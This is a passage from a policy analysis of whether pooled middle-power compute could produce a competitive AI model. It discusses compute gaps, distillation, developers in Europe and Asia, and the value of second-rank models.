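ln(10) ÷ ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

Most measured gaps are between three and eight months, so the Chinese labs do somewhat better than expected given their chips. They may be using their chips more efficiently or learning from the leaders' models, or the tests may overstate their models' abilities.

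A pool might not do as well as Chinese labs have, because its compute shortage could be much worse than their roughly tenfold one. If frontier training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, the leaders' largest run will use hundreds of times as much compute as the large pool's by the time the pool's fleet of chips is complete. The gap would be about tenfold only if growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year.

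### Distillation

One disputed explanation for the Chinese labs' success is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends a large number of questions to a model such as Claude, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model picks up much of the stronger model's skill without its developer paying for the research behind it. (In the original technique, the student model also learns the probability that the teacher model assigned to every possible next word. Companies that sell access usually hide most of these probabilities, so outsiders have to work from the text.)

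The data is very cheap. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives prices that imply $20 per million tokens for the output of Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate:

4 billion tokens × $20 per million = $80,000

100 billion tokens × $20 per million = $2 million

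Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude by training on its outputs, but how much they gained is hard to tell. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, they reached a given score on a science test with several times less pre-training compute than usual, and on a mathematics test with at least hundreds of times less. Gains that vary so much between subjects may not carry over to general ability. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the techniques behind it. From this rather thin evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

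Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks distillation explains very little of Kimi K3's success. He attributes it to Moonshot's steady work on data, algorithms and training environments. He also points out that to reason well across many kinds of task, a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own trial and error. A developer that uses distillation still has to pay for this training.

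A pool could use distillation at the start but shouldn't rely on it. American labs' terms of service forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs, and a group of allied governments would find that harder to ignore than a start-up would. If Washington closed access, the pool would lose its teacher altogether. It could keep using answers it had already collected, but they would soon be out of date. At the growth rates above, losing a three- to fivefold saving would set a follower back five to seven months:

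ln(3) ÷ ln(15) = 0.41 years

ln(5) ÷ ln(15) = 0.59 years

Chinese open-weight models would be the best substitute, since the US government can't switch off a model that people have already downloaded. The pool would have the teacher's weights, so it could use the original form of distillation. But the teacher would be about three months behind the public frontier, and the pool's own training run might take another three months. The pool would also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights, and Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. If the American labs managed to stop everyone from distilling their models, the Chinese models would also lose whatever they had gained from distillation.

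### Developers in the middle powers

Mistral was once among the leading open-weight developers. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* recounts that in December 2023 Mistral's Mixtral model raised hopes of matching GPT-4, before OpenAI's newer models pulled away. Mistral trained its largest model of 2025 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, less than a fifth as many chips as Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. Its open-weight models now trail Kimi K3.1 Pro, which puts them more than three months behind the frontier.

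Brookings notes that Mistral now also sells computing capacity and hosts other developers' models, and that it increasingly depends on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a funder and customer. Mistral still develops models, but these services are a safer source of income than competing with OpenAI.

Moonshot did better than Mistral even though press reports of their funding rounds suggest it had raised no more money by the end of 2025. China has many more developers working on similar models, and they publish much of what they learn. Their researchers also cost less. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn $100,000–200,000 a year at DeepSeek, against about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Leicht budgets several times more than either figure because he wants to recruit mostly from American labs. A project that trained its own researchers could pay far less, but it would take years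 longer.

Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both founded in 2019, have joined forces. Cohere has concentrated on models that businesses can run on their own machines. Its Command A, from March 2025, needs only two chips to run. Leicht judges that none of Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha has come anywhere near the frontier.

South Korea's government pays several groups of companies to compete at building a national model. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes eight Korean ones from 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese, and the country's science ministry counted four more in the first half of 2026. Brookings calls this striking given the money spent, but says Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. Being on the list is also weak evidence that a model is strong, since models can qualify for reasons other than their scores.

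Switzerland's Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, shows what a public research project can do. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about an eightieth of Grok 4's training run. The developers found that Apertus roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on general language tests, which was fourteen months older and not a frontier model even when it came out. But the Swiss team had other goals. It published its training data and methods as well as the weights, and gave unusual attention to smaller languages.

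Japan's new project, Noetra, will have much more computing power than any of these had for training. It has 44 investors, including the bank MUFG, and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. If each Rubin chip does 3.5 times the work of a Blackwell chip, the cluster will equal about 220,000 H100s, or three-fifths of the small pool. But Noetra is building models for robots and factories rather than a competitor to Claude.

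Developers in middle powers have so far trained their models with smaller budgets than even the small pool would have. Their results are therefore better evidence of what developers can do with a small budget than of what European or Korean engineers could do with a large one.

### Whether second place is worth having

Leicht argues that a follower fails just when a government needs it, because if the United States cut off access to the best American models, the follower's researchers could no longer distil them or even try them out.

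The Chinese labs are the best evidence against this. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, yet Chinese labs have stayed within months of them. If Lambert is right that distillation mattered little, a capable follower could cope with losing access to frontier models better than Leicht fears. But Chinese engineers can still reach American models through intermediaries, so nobody has yet tested how a follower does with no access to frontier models.

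A government that wants a model that trails the frontier only as a fallback can already download one for free from Moonshot, a Chinese developer. Paying tens of billions for another makes sense only if Chinese models are too risky to use, as many governments would say they are in a hospital or an electricity grid.

Relying on a second-rank model looks much worse in cybersecurity. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A country with only its own second-rank model would not have this head start. A model can still be powerful without being the best, however. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

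Brookings wants middle powers to concentrate instead on AI for factories, railways, ports, hospitals and power grids, where buyers care who operates a system and under whose laws. Japanese and European manufacturers have data from their machines that OpenAI can't easily get, and they could train shared models without moving that data out of their factories. Governments would support this by agreeing to buy from each other's suppliers. Middle powers would use American or Chinese open-weight models where those are good enough and safe to adapt. In October 2026, Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European digital infrastructure, also put industrial uses and control ahead of matching the frontier.

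This plan also has problems. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so it is a stronger competitor in factories than the United States is. Noetra will use American chips, which are subject to American export rules. Brookings expects the plan to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, in the same range as Leicht's $500 billion. However, the plan could start small and earn money sooner, whereas a partly built frontier lab would be of little use.

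Leicht's best reply is that none of this helps if the most capable general models give their owners a decisive military or economic advantage. A country could have excellent factory software and still be at the mercy of whoever controlled those models. He thinks followers weaken American companies' bargaining position and let firms train models on private data. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, but he objects to presenting them as a substitute for the frontier.

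The newest models' advantage depends on the task. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, who considers cheaper models good enough for many routine tasks at up to a fiftieth of the cost. But when Epoch AI tested six models on eleven tasks from its own research and design work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. A rail operator could probably manage with a model from last spring. The staff of a pooled project would find that much harder, because they would be trying to catch up with researchers who had better models.
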